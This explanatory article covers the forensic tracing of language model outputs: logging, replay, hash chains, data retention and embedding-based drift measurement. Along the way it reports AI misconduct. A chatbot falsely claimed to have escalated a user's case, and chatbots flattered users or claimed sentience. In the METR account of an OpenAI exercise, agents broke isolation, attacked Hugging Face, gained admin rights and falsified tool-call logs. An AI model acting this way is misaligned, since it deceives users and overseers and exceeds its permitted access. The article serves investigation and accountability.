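# Forensic Analysis of Language Model Outputs: Tracing Conversations and Their Sources in Training Data

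## What it means to trace an output to its source

Forensic analysis of language model outputs tries to find out why a language model produced a particular piece of text. A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of writing to predict how a text continues. A chatbot is a language model trained further to answer people. Chatbots sometimes surprise even the people who built them by repeating a stranger's address, flattering a user into a bad decision, or solving a problem that seemed too hard for them. To find out where such a reply came from, investigators look back through both the conversation and the model's training.

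An invented case, the awakening example, contains most of the difficulties of tracing an output to its source. A user talks with a chatbot about physics and about the chatbot itself. After 200 turns, the chatbot tells the user that it has awakened and has found a new theory of physics. Similar conversations have really happened. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Nine of the logs involved novel pseudoscientific theories, nine involved discussions of AI sentience, and the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2 percent of their messages. These users came forward because something had gone wrong, so the figures don't show how often ordinary conversations end this way.

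### Where the words could have come from

The user may have supplied the words in an output. In the logs of Moore and colleagues, one person asked a chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality and pasted the message into many conversations. Eventually the chatbot replied that the message had caused "emergent behavior". That vocabulary was already in the context, so explaining it does not require a theory of training data. The context is all the text the model receives when it produces a reply. Besides the user's messages, it includes the chatbot's own earlier replies, any documents that the surrounding software fetched, and usually a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the user does not see.

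Text from the first stage of training is another possible source. The books and web pages used in that stage presumably include many novels about machines that become conscious and many amateur theories of everything.

An output can also come from later training, in which developers reward some replies over others. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy (agreeing with and flattering the user) notes that companies want products people enjoy, and that well-written flattery beats a correct answer in a non-negligible share of comparisons. A model trained this way might well congratulate an enthusiastic amateur on a breakthrough.

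Chance also affects the output. A chatbot normally picks its words at random from a range of likely ones, so given the same context, it may claim to have awakened on one run and give a polite disclaimer on the next. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) lists this "decoding noise" among the hidden factors behind an answer, along with the distribution of the training data and the model's general tendencies.

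Pang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Sourcing*, put nearly the whole inventory into one expression:

P(y | x, E, M, T, θ)

This is the probability of the reply y, given the user's prompt x, external context E (such as retrieved documents), the model M, its training data T, and its weights θ, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Rewards affect the reply only through θ. The expression is a probability because the reply depends partly on chance.

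### How a model is trained and how it produces a reply

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the model predicts each token from the ones before it. The training program computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It then computes a gradient to find which direction to move each weight to reduce the loss, moves all the weights slightly in that direction, and goes on to the next batch of text. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) mentions one web corpus of 15 trillion tokens and a model with a trillion weights.

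Each training document slightly changes the same shared weights instead of being stored separately. The weights contain no link back to the document, which is why outputs are hard to trace. Sometimes a model reproduces specific training text exactly or nearly so, which researchers call memorisation. It can also generalise, or correctly handle cases that no training example covers directly.

Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may add another one. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to predict the next token in curated dialogues between a user and a helpful assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and training adjusts the language model to produce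 answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation uses the same kind of pairs without a separate reward model.

Training stages differ in size, but size is a poor guide to their effect. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, reports about 0.6 billion tokens for fine-tuning and 4 trillion for pretraining. She counted phrases in both kinds of data and found that the stock sentences in which chatbots deny being conscious hardly occurred in the pretraining text but were common in the small set of example dialogues used for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning made first-person AI language the default, and preference optimisation then suppressed claims of being conscious. Her models had between 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial systems, so the result shows where to look for the source of such language, but the details may not carry over to those systems.

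To produce a reply, the software assembles the context and adds markers that show whose turn it is to speak, the chat template. These markers matter more than one might think. When Šekrst left them out, most of the trained self-description disappeared and the models fell back towards base-model behaviour, a larger effect than any rewording of the question that she had designed. The model then computes layer after layer of numbers, its activations, and ends with a score zᵢ for every token in its vocabulary. (An embedding is also a list of numbers, one that represents a text so that texts with similar meaning lie close together.) A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

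pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

Here τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the draw favors high-scoring tokens. Suppose that only two tokens can follow the words "I am": "software" with a score of 2 and "awake" with a score of 1. At τ = 1 the probability of "awake" is 27 percent. At τ = 0.5 it falls to 12 percent, and at τ = 2 it rises to 38 percent. The software draws one token and appends it, and the model computes new scores from the longer text. An unlucky draw therefore affects what follows, because every token after "awake" continues a text in which the chatbot is awake. Long conversations also offer many chances for such a draw. If the claim had a one percent chance of appearing in any single reply, and the replies were independent (they are not), a conversation with a hundred replies would contain it with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

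The user's messages do not change the model's weights, as Hohensinner and colleagues stress; only training does. So unless the developer swapped the model midway, the chatbot has the same weights at turn 200 as at turn 1, and any change in its behavior comes from the context or from chance. Training can explain why the model could produce this story at all, and why a long conversation about consciousness led to a story about awakening rather than something duller.

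### Three meanings of "came from"

"This output came from that source" can mean that the output resembles the source, that the developer trained the model on the source, or that the output would have been different without the source. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) distinguish similarity, use in any capacity, and causal influence in nearly the same way in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*. They warn that similarity does not show that the model relied on a text.

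Suppose the new theory of physics includes the sentence "Gravity is memory seen from outside."

- A blogger publishes almost the same sentence a year after the developer finished training. The output resembles the post, but the model never trained on it and would have written the sentence anyway.
- The pretraining text included a dishwasher manual. The developer trained the model on it, yet it looks nothing like the theory, and leaving it out would have made no difference worth measuring.
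- At turn 40 the user wrote "drop the disclaimers and speak freely". That message looks nothing like the theory either, and it was in no training set. Without it, the chatbot would have gone on answering homework questions.

The third meaning is best tested by comparing the probability of an output with and without the source, rather than by comparing two single replies. Removing even the dishwasher manual would shift the weights slightly, and a slight shift can change which reply is randomly drawn. The result also depends on how much is removed. If a thousand web pages contained the gravity sentence, deleting any one of them might barely change the sentence's probability, while deleting all thousand might make it very unlikely. Testing each page separately would then miss their combined effect.

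Resemblance is the easiest of the three to see and to overinterpret. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) reports that models trained independently by different parties on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its derivative. *DataDignity* (2026) notes that when tracing an output to a single document, a shared rare name or distinctive phrase can make a plain text search look like a successful trace.

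Which meaning matters depends on who is asking. A contributor who wants acknowledgment may care only whether the developer used the work. An engineer who wants the awakenings to stop needs the third meaning, which requires a counterfactual test. The engineer changes or removes the supposed cause, runs the process again, and sees whether the effect changes. This takes little compute when the supposed cause is a message in the context. Testing training data this way requires retraining the model, which is why much of training data attribution (the family of methods that score training examples by their contribution to an output) relies on estimates such as influence functions.

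### What each level of access allows

An investigator can only run the tests that the available access permits.

| Access | What the investigator holds | Questions that become possible |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | The visible messages, as a user can export them | Who first wrote "awake"? How did the wording change from turn to turn? |
| Programming interface | A way to send the model any context and collect many replies, sometimes with token probabilities | Does the awakening return on a second run? Does it vanish without the message at turn 40? |
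| Open weights | The model itself, with its activations and gradients | How probable was this exact reply? Which internal computations affect it? |
| Open weights and data | The training text as well, ideally with checkpoints (copies of the model from different moments in training) | Does the gravity sentence occur in the data? At which stage did the behaviour appear? Does it survive retraining without the suspected documents? |
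| The developer's own records | The log of the conversation (system prompt, model version, settings, retrieved text, tool calls) and the post-training examples and rewards | What did the model receive that the user never saw? Did a reward favour this kind of claim? |

A model's API does not necessarily reproduce the product that the user had. The product may rewrite prompts before they reach the model or filter replies afterwards. Hohensinner and colleagues call these steps grey zones because only some systems include them. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, tested both the chat product and the API. Reviewers noted claims of consciousness from GPT-4o through both routes, while their notes on GPT-5 describe a model that kept to its position as a machine. The two routes agreed in this respect, but an investigator has to check this each time.

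The more access investigators have to a model, the less likely it is to be the one whose output they want to explain. Šekrst could trace a sentence from the training data to the chatbot because the developers of Pythia and OLMo 2 had published their data and intermediate training stages. She could not have done this for a frontier system. Most people trying to explain a chatbot's apparent awakening have a transcript and perhaps access to the chat interface, so they can test causes in the conversation but can only argue by analogy about causes in the training.

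### Why asking the model is weak evidence

A chatbot's answer about where it got an idea is not reliable evidence of the source. The question is added to the context, and the model generates a likely continuation by the same sampling process as before. An ordinary chatbot does not search its training set when it answers, and its answer may not draw on the computation that produced the earlier reply.

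A chatbot's false claims about itself can be very convincing. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes the case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner whom ChatGPT persuaded that he had discovered a new mathematical formula. When Brooks realised what had happened, the chatbot told him that it was escalating the conversation inside OpenAI and that "multiple critical flags" had been submitted. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for years, knew of no such ability but found the claims so persuasive that he asked the company. OpenAI confirmed that the ability did not exist, which further questioning of the chatbot could not have established.

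In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) tested whether models' explanations of their answers mention a cause he had planted. Before multiple-choice questions, he added a sentence in which a domain expert endorsed a wrong option. Across 2,116 questions, this raised the rate at which three small open models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, from a baseline near 22 percent. When he asked the models why they had chosen it, the explanations credited the expert in at most 1.8 percent of cases for three of the four models he tested, and in 6.4 percent for the fourth. An investigator who trusted these explanations would have missed the main cause nearly every time. The models may still use the cue while writing the explanation without mentioning it, and his experiments intervening on activations did not settle whether they do.

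Larger models may have the same problem. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on guessing an author's age, revealed the right answer, and asked for an explanation. The explanation attributed the error to the text or the setup in only 4 of 603 sessions. The study concludes that such explanations are better read as a genre of plausible text than as a record of how the model reached its judgment.

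There is evidence on the other side. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had other models predict how a model would behave, with and without its self-explanations, and for the best models the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. So they do carry information about a model's decision criteria, though the same study caught Claude Opus 4.5 giving a highly misleading one. Predicting the next answer is also an easier job than naming an origin. A model can describe its own habits tolerably well and have no idea which documents or rewards produced them. (Whether "I have awakened" could be evidence of an inner state is a different question again.)

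A developer can train a model to report which source a behaviour came from. *DebugLM* (2026) does this by attaching provenance tags to the data during training. The method requires control of the training run, so nobody can add it to a closed model afterwards.

Any other model's account of its own sources is at most a lead to test. If the chatbot in the awakening example claims that it woke up when the user gave it a name, an investigator with access to a programming interface can delete the message containing the name, rerun the conversation a few dozen times, and count how often the chatbot still claims to have woken up.

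## Recording a conversation so that it can be examined

Deleting a message and rerunning the conversation only works if someone has kept everything the model received. A user's exported transcript usually omits much of this, so the investigator needs the log.

### What a usable log contains

The exact context of each reply is the most important thing to record. Besides the messages, the system prompt and any retrieved documents, it can include stored memories (notes about the user that a chatbot product saves and inserts into later conversations) and the results of tool calls, in which the model uses other software to run a search or a program. Some earlier messages may also be missing, because a model accepts only a limited amount of text and the software may drop or summarise the oldest messages in a long conversation. By turn 200 of the awakening example, the message "drop the disclaimers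 and speak freely" from turn 40 may no longer have been in the context. If so, deleting it and rerunning only the last turn would change nothing, even though it had shaped many of the replies still in the context.

Even a program on the user's own computer can save something other than what the model received. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (Murtuza, 2026) examines LM Studio, a desktop program for running language models. LM Studio saves the user's raw input in its chats, but it applies a template to that input before the model receives it, so the saved text may differ from what the model received. The final version appears only in a live stream, which is lost unless the user redirects it to a file.

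The log needs to include the text of each retrieved document as well as its address, because a web page can change after the conversation. It also needs to include the request and result of each tool call. When ChatGPT told Allan Brooks that it was escalating his conversation inside OpenAI, a complete record of tool calls would have shown that ChatGPT had sent nothing.

One product name can cover several versions of a model. If a chatbot's tone changes abruptly at turn 120, the investigator needs the model version and the timestamps to find out whether the developer switched models at that point. Reproducing a reply also requires the sampling settings, such as the temperature and the seed (a number that starts the random draw), if the software used one. Some programming interfaces also return token probabilities, which show whether "awake" was a likely continuation or a rare draw.

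Chat products often let users edit an earlier message or regenerate a reply, and an exported transcript may contain only the final version. Suppose a user regenerates a reply until the chatbot claims to be conscious, and each attempt has a 10 percent chance of producing that claim. The user has a 47 percent chance of getting it within six attempts (1 − 0.9⁶). A transcript that shows only the last attempt makes the claim look much more typical of the model than it is.

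### How a missing memory misleads

Suppose that on the morning after the awakening the user opens a new chat, types "Good morning", and exports the short transcript for an investigator. An invented log of the same exchange might contain this:

| Item | Value in the log | In the exported transcript? |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 May, 08:12:09 UTC | No |
| Model requested | chat-large | No |
| Model that answered | chat-large-0428 | No |
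| System prompt | "Be warm. Use saved memories to keep continuity with the user." | No |
| Saved memory, written 3 May | "User calls the assistant Iris and believes it woke up today." | No |
| Temperature | 1.0 | No |
| User's message | "Good morning" | Yes |
| Discarded reply | "Good morning! How can I help?" | No |
| Final reply | "Good morning. I am still awake." | Yes |
| Probability of "awake" at that point | 62 percent | No |

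Judging by the transcript alone, a two-word greeting prompted the chatbot to claim that it was awake. The investigator would probably conclude that training had given the model a habit of volunteering such claims, and might spend weeks searching for the documents responsible. The log includes a simpler likely cause, a memory that contained the idea and a system prompt that told the model to use it. Rerunning the exchange without the memory would test this explanation. To learn how the claim first arose on 3 May, the investigator would also need the log of that earlier conversation.

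### Conventions for logging model calls

Researchers in digital forensics had begun to ask for such records by 2024, when *Towards Large Language Model (LLM) Forensics Using LLM-based Invocation Log Analysis* (2024) proposed logging every call to a model so that investigators could analyse attacks afterwards. A common format is now taking shape. OpenTelemetry is an open project that defines standard formats for monitoring software, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the fields for recording a call to a model. (A span is the record of one operation.)

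The fields cover much of the sample record, including the system instructions, the messages in the order the software sent them, the arguments and results of tool calls, the temperature, the seed and an identifier for the conversation. Separate fields record the model requested (for example, "gpt-4") and the model that answered ("gpt-4-0613"). For retrieved documents, the conventions specify at least an identifier and a relevance score, so a log that follows them could still omit what the document contained when it was retrieved. The fields for a model call do not include token probabilities.

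A more serious gap for an investigator is that OpenTelemetry's default setting records when each call happened, which model answered and how many tokens it used, but not the instructions, inputs or outputs. OpenTelemetry leaves this content out because it is sensitive and often large. Developers can opt in to recording it, or store it separately under tighter access controls and keep only a reference in the monitoring data. In both cases, the conventions let them filter or shorten messages first, so the investigator has to ask what the software cut.

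The format may still change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026, still marked them as in development, and had made no official release by 21 August.

### What investigators recover from a device

If nobody set up logging, the user's computer may still hold a good record of the conversation. In *LangurTrace*, Jeong, Lee and Park (2025) examined six Windows programs for running or talking to language models, and built a tool that collects the data these programs leave on disk. Chatbox, for example, keeps the system prompt, the messages with timestamps, and the name of the model behind each reply in a single file.

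The device can hold a record of the conversation even when the model ran in the cloud. Programs that connect to a cloud model with an access key usually store the conversation locally and resend it with every call. As Jeong and colleagues point out, the provider typically keeps no conversation history in that case, though some interfaces retain limited logs. When the conversation takes place in the provider's own web product, the history stays on the provider's servers.

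The tool read everything that users had not deleted. In each of five programs, the researchers held 100 chats and deleted 50 through the normal menus. They recovered all 50 from Jan, which copies conversations into a detailed activity log, and 29 from Chatbox, which makes backups from time to time. They recovered none from LM Studio, Msty or GPT4All, although Msty still held all 50 deleted attachments. These rates are probably minimums, since the researchers did not try established techniques such as examining the computer's memory or its automatic disk snapshots. Murtuza considers deleted LM Studio chats highly recoverable from disk space that the system has marked as free.

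Records can also be incomplete even when nothing has been deleted. Murtuza ran a script of ten prompts through three programs on both Windows and Linux. LM Studio saved every prompt and reply. Ollama's history file held all ten prompts but no replies. In interactive mode, llama.cpp wrote nothing from the conversation to disk. An investigator with only Ollama's history file could establish what the user asked but would have to rerun the model to see what it might have answered.

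### Why a replay may not match

To reproduce a reply, the investigator sends the logged context to the same model with the same settings. At any temperature above zero, the model samples tokens at random, so the reply can differ. At zero, the softmax formula would divide by zero, so software picks the highest-scoring token every time instead. This should make the replies identical, but they often still differ.

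The cause is rounding. A model's scores are sums of many numbers, which the hardware stores with limited precision, so the order of addition affects the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the two small numbers are added first, they make 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A server handles many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change how the hardware divides up the additions. The same context can therefore get slightly different scores depending on how busy the server is. Usually this has no visible effect, but if "software" and "awake" are nearly tied, it can change which one scores higher, and so change the rest of the reply. Fixing the seed doesn't remove the problem, and OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely" to return the same result.

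A single replay is therefore weak evidence in either direction. If the chatbot claims to be awake in 40 percent of replies to a given context, one replay has a 60 percent chance of not showing the claim. Investigators need to compare rates instead. Suppose the claim appears in 20 of 50 replies with the saved memory and in 5 of 50 without it. The difference is 30 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 14 to 46 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Even if the claim never appeared in 50 replies without the memory, its true rate could be as high as about 6 percent.

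Replaying a whole conversation is harder than replaying one reply, because the user's messages respond to what the chatbot said the first time. Once a replayed reply differs, the user's next message may no longer make sense. Investigators can avoid this by testing one turn at a time, always starting from the logged context. They can also have a person or another model play the user, but then the stand-in's behaviour also varies. Any replay requires the model to still be available, and developers withdraw old versions.

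### Making changes to a log visible

A log is much weaker evidence if somebody could have edited it unnoticed. A chain of hashes makes later edits visible. A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length, and changing a single character of the text produces a completely different string. With a sound hash function, nobody has a practical way to construct a second text with the same hash.

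1. The software writes the first record, r₁, and computes its hash, h₁ = H(r₁).
2. For each later record, it joins the previous hash to the new record and hashes the two together: hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ), where ‖ means "followed by".
3. At regular intervals it sends the latest hash to someone outside the organisation, who stores it with the date.
4. To check the log, an investigator recomputes the whole chain from the first record and compares the result with the stored hashes.

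Suppose someone at the company deletes "drop the disclaimers and speak freely" from record 40. That changes h₄₀ and, because each hash feeds into the next, every later hash. The forger could recompute the later hashes, but the new chain would not match the outside copy from the third step. Records written since the last deposit lack this protection. In *A Forensic Logging Framework for LLMs*, Tziakouris and Biasiotto (2025) argue that existing systems do not give investigators reliable records, and they propose similar tamper-evident logs of prompts, responses and tool calls, with model versions and timestamps.

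A hash chain can show that a record has not changed since the software wrote it, but not that the record was accurate and complete when written.

### Reading the logs of 1,200 agents

False entries of that kind turned up in the logs of an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was running a hacking exercise for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to reconstruct what had happened, as described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

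The investigators received the message board as 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. They also had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, many of which were millions of tokens long. OpenAI had at first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they were a poor guide to what the other agents were doing. For the third visit, OpenAI provided a broader set, selected by whether an agent had used the board. The investigators substantially revised their report over the course of the visits.

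The investigators tested how complete the final set was by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts had gaps, however, so the investigators held only a bit over 90 percent of that activity. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

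Three people could not read all this in six days, so they delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to describe events from the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, and so described deceptive behaviour too charitably. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself powered about 5 percent of the agents involved in the incident. METR found no case of it lying in the analysis but could not rule that out. The anecdotes in the report therefore deserve less trust than the simple counts, though some of the counts also depend on the same model's classifications.

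At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contained tool calls that the agents had deliberately falsified. One transcript shows a command that should print "REAL", followed by the output "SPOOFTEST", because a different command had run in its place. A hash chain would have preserved this false entry unchanged. All the falsifications the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but a skilful one might leave no trace in a transcript, and their automated search missed at least one case they knew about.

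By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had gained administrator rights on a system that ran it. METR thought it unlikely that they had materially altered the record, but could not rule it out. The investigators also did not know why so many agents stopped early on 12 July. Most importantly for tracing causes, they could not run the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. They could therefore read the agents' stated reasons for joining the attack, but could not remove a message from an agent's context and test whether the agent would still join. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

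### Duties to keep logs and duties to delete them

The European Union's AI Act will make some logging compulsory. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and organisations that use these systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. These duties may not help much with a case like the awakening example, because the Act does not normally classify a general-purpose chatbot as high-risk, and Article 12 covers events relevant to risks and monitoring but does not specify that the full context of every reply must be recorded.

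Data protection law, however, limits how long organisations can keep records of conversations. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires them to keep personal data no longer than they need it, and in many circumstances gives people the right to have it erased. Chat records can be unusually personal. Murtuza notes that people type medical, financial and business secrets into chatbots believing that nobody else will read them, and that an investigator searching for evidence of one crime must stay within the warrant.

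Chats that users delete may still be kept for a lawsuit. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had chosen to erase, in the copyright case that *The New York Times* and others had brought against the company. OpenAI objected that this violated its users' privacy. Its general duty to preserve new chats ended that September, but it had to keep the logs it had already preserved. The court later ordered it to hand over a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

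Developers can reduce the conflict by designing the log for deletion. Tziakouris and Biasiotto's proposal includes selective redaction and retention limits. In a hash chain, the software can hash each record separately and put only that hash into the chain: hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(rᵢ)). It can then erase the text of record 40 but keep H(r₄₀), so that the rest of the log can still be verified. Someone could still guess a short message and check the guess against the hash, so the software should add a random string to each record before hashing it and erase that string along with the text. An investigator could then confirm that record 40 had existed and that the others were intact, but could no longer rerun the conversation with the erased message included.

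## Measuring how the meaning of a conversation changes

Someone who reads the full log of the awakening example may see roughly where the conversation turned from physics to awakening. To compare hundreds of conversations, or to show a sceptic that the change is more than an impression, an investigator has to measure it.

### Following a conversation through its embeddings

The usual method computes an embedding for each message and tracks how the embeddings move.

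1. Split the log into turns. Keep the user's messages and the chatbot's replies as separate series, since either can change course first.
2. Embed every turn with the same embedding model. Many of these models read only the first few hundred tokens, so the investigator may have to cut long replies into pieces and average the results.
3. Compute the similarity of each turn to the one before it and to the opening. The standard measure is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖). It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
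4. Look for the turns where the course changes.

The third step needs both comparisons because a conversation can go a long way in small steps. Suppose that embeddings had only two dimensions and that each turn rotated the embedding by 30 degrees:

| Turn | Direction | Similarity to the previous turn | Similarity to the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | – | 1 |
| 2 | 30° | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 60° | 0.87 | 0.50 |
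| 4 | 90° | 0.87 | 0 |

Each turn is similar in meaning to the one before it, but the fourth is unrelated to the first. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and some models give even unrelated texts similarity scores well above 0. The investigator therefore needs a baseline, such as the similarity between turns from unrelated conversations.

For the fourth step, one simple method averages the two turns before each point and the two turns after it, and computes D = 1 − cos(average before, average after). In the rotating conversation, D is 0.5 everywhere, so no single turn is the turning point. If a conversation jumps by 90 degrees between turns 4 and 5 and then stays there, D is 1 at the jump, 0.29 one step to either side and 0 elsewhere. Averaging over more turns reduces noise but locates the change less precisely. To check whether a peak could be due to chance, the investigator can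 shuffle the turns many times and record the highest peak each time. A peak higher than the shuffled ones shows that the order of the turns matters, but a gradual drift could also produce such a peak.

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) applies measurements of this kind to debates between language models. The debates kept moving away from their opening over 20 turns, and the models repeated themselves more and more. For the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, the overlap in wording between consecutive turns levelled off between 0.67 and 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. Embedding similarity did not rise with it and in several cases fell, so an investigator checking whether a chatbot has got stuck should measure both.

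### Where debates between models end up

Ko and Geiping mainly asked whether each model has its own region that its conversations tend towards, whatever the topic. They call such a region attractor-like, after the states that a physical system settles into. An earlier example is the "spiritual bliss" that Anthropic reported in conversations between copies of Claude.

The debates covered 20 controversial topics, from zoos to the death penalty. Each opened with a neutral remark, and two models then argued for 20 turns, one instructed to support a proposition and the other to oppose it. Some debates were between copies of the same model, and others paired different models from a set of seven. An eighth model, Claude Opus, debated only itself, for ten turns.

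Raw embeddings would mostly have sorted the replies by topic, so the researchers subtracted the average embedding of all replies on the same topic:

xᵢ = eᵢ − (average of e over all replies on that topic)

Suppose that two models' replies about zoos lie at (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their replies about the death penalty at (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). After subtracting each topic's average, the first model is at (0, 1) on both topics and the second is at (0, −1). These new positions show how each model differs from the others on the same subject, which includes much of its style.

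They then took each model's final replies when it debated itself and computed a basin separation score. For a model A whose final replies s have the average μ:

- W(A) = the average of ‖s − μ‖², or how widely A's own final replies spread
- d²(A, B) = the average of ‖s − t‖² over all pairs of a final reply s from A and a final reply t from B
- S(A) = the smallest d²(A, B) over all other models B, divided by W(A)

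| Model | Basin separation score | Spread across topics, last turn ÷ first turn | Pull towards partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| Claude Haiku | 2.31 | 1.49 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus | 1.84 | 2.59 | – |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 1.31 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 1.48 | 0.52 |
| Nemotron | 1.50 | 1.51 | 0.59 |

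Ko and Geiping take a score above 1 as a sign that a model's region is separate from its nearest neighbour's. All eight models score above 1, but any model would, because the average squared distance between A's replies and B's equals W(A) plus the average squared distance of B's replies from A's centre. This makes the score 1 plus a term that cannot be negative. Two models whose final replies had the same distribution would score 2, and four of the eight scored less than that. For those four, Gemini Flash's final replies were closer to the model's centre, in average squared distance, than the model's own were.

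Other results in the study are better evidence. A silhouette score compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group, and runs from −1 to 1. The score was 0.07 when the final replies were grouped by model, which is weak but higher than random relabelling produced, and −0.03 when they were grouped by topic. So where a conversation ends does depend partly on the model. "Attractor" is a strong word for this, however, because the replies on different topics moved closer together between the first turn and the last for only three of the eight models, and spread out for the other five.

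When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6 percent closer together than when each had debated itself. To find out which of them had moved, the researchers drew a line from one model's usual endpoint s_A to the other's, s_B, and measured how far along it A's new endpoint m lay:

α = (m − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / ‖s_B − s_A‖²

The score runs from 0, where the model has not moved towards its partner, to 1, where it has moved all the way. Claude Haiku moved least, at 0.27. Nemotron moved towards Haiku by 0.54 more than Haiku moved towards Nemotron, and GPT-4o mini, Gemini Flash and Grok also clearly moved more towards Haiku than Haiku moved towards them. For Qwen the difference was only 0.04, with a confidence interval that included zero. GPT-4.1 nano appears to be the most easily moved model, but it was paired only with GPT-4o mini, so its score may reflect that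 pairing.

Ko and Geiping ran three controls. With neutral roles in place of supporter and opposer, the models still diverged. Selected debates, each run three times, ended in comparable regions. With a second embedding model, broadly the same pairs converged. These controls make it unlikely that the pattern comes only from the assigned roles, a single chance run or one embedding model. The debates still differ from the awakening example because nobody had a personal stake in the outcome, the models had instructions to write for a "vibrant online discussion forum", and the debates lasted 20 turns, a tenth of the example's length. A human user might also resist or yield to a model's influence quite differently from Nemotron.

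### Changes that embeddings miss

The sentences "I am awake" and "I am not awake" tend to have similar embeddings. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes this to the way embedding models learn to represent words by their contexts, which are much the same for opposites. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) adds that similarity, as researchers usually define it, is mainly about topic.

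The embedding may nevertheless encode the negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined models that embed both images and text, and found that adding "not" shifted the embedding by about 31 percent of its length, in a fairly consistent direction. The similarity comparison made poor use of this shift. If a shift of that size were at right angles to the original embedding, the cosine between a statement and its denial would still be 0.96. A plot of cosine similarity will hardly show the shift, but an investigator could train a classifier to detect it.

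Irony is presumably at least as hard, because a user who writes "wonderful, my toaster has a soul too" uses a believer's vocabulary. For drift research, the most damaging omission may be a change of stance on the same topic. If the chatbot argues at turn 10 that software cannot be conscious and at turn 190 that it is conscious itself, both replies concern machine consciousness and share most of their words.

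Ko and Geiping therefore measured stance separately, by having each model rate six statements about the topic from 1 to 5 after every turn. GPT models instructed to oppose a proposition sometimes ended up supporting it. Grok showed the reverse of the problem, since the embeddings of its supporting and opposing replies became similar while the stated positions stayed apart. An investigator can measure stance in a logged conversation the same way, by adding a rating question to a copy of the context at each turn and sampling the model's answers.

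### Coding turns with a codebook

Social scientists have long dealt with this kind of meaning by having people sort texts into categories, using a codebook that lists the categories and the rules for applying them. For the awakening example, a codebook might define "claims awareness" as any reply in which the chatbot says in its own voice that it is conscious, excluding quotations, hypothetical cases and fiction that the user asked for. Moore and colleagues counted a similar category, messages in which chatbots presented themselves as sentient.

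Two people first code the same sample independently, then discuss their disagreements and tighten the definitions. A language model can then apply the finished codebook to thousands of messages. Its prompt should include the earlier turns that a message depends on, but not the investigator's theory about where the drift began. Finally, people code a new sample, and the investigator compares their labels with the model's.

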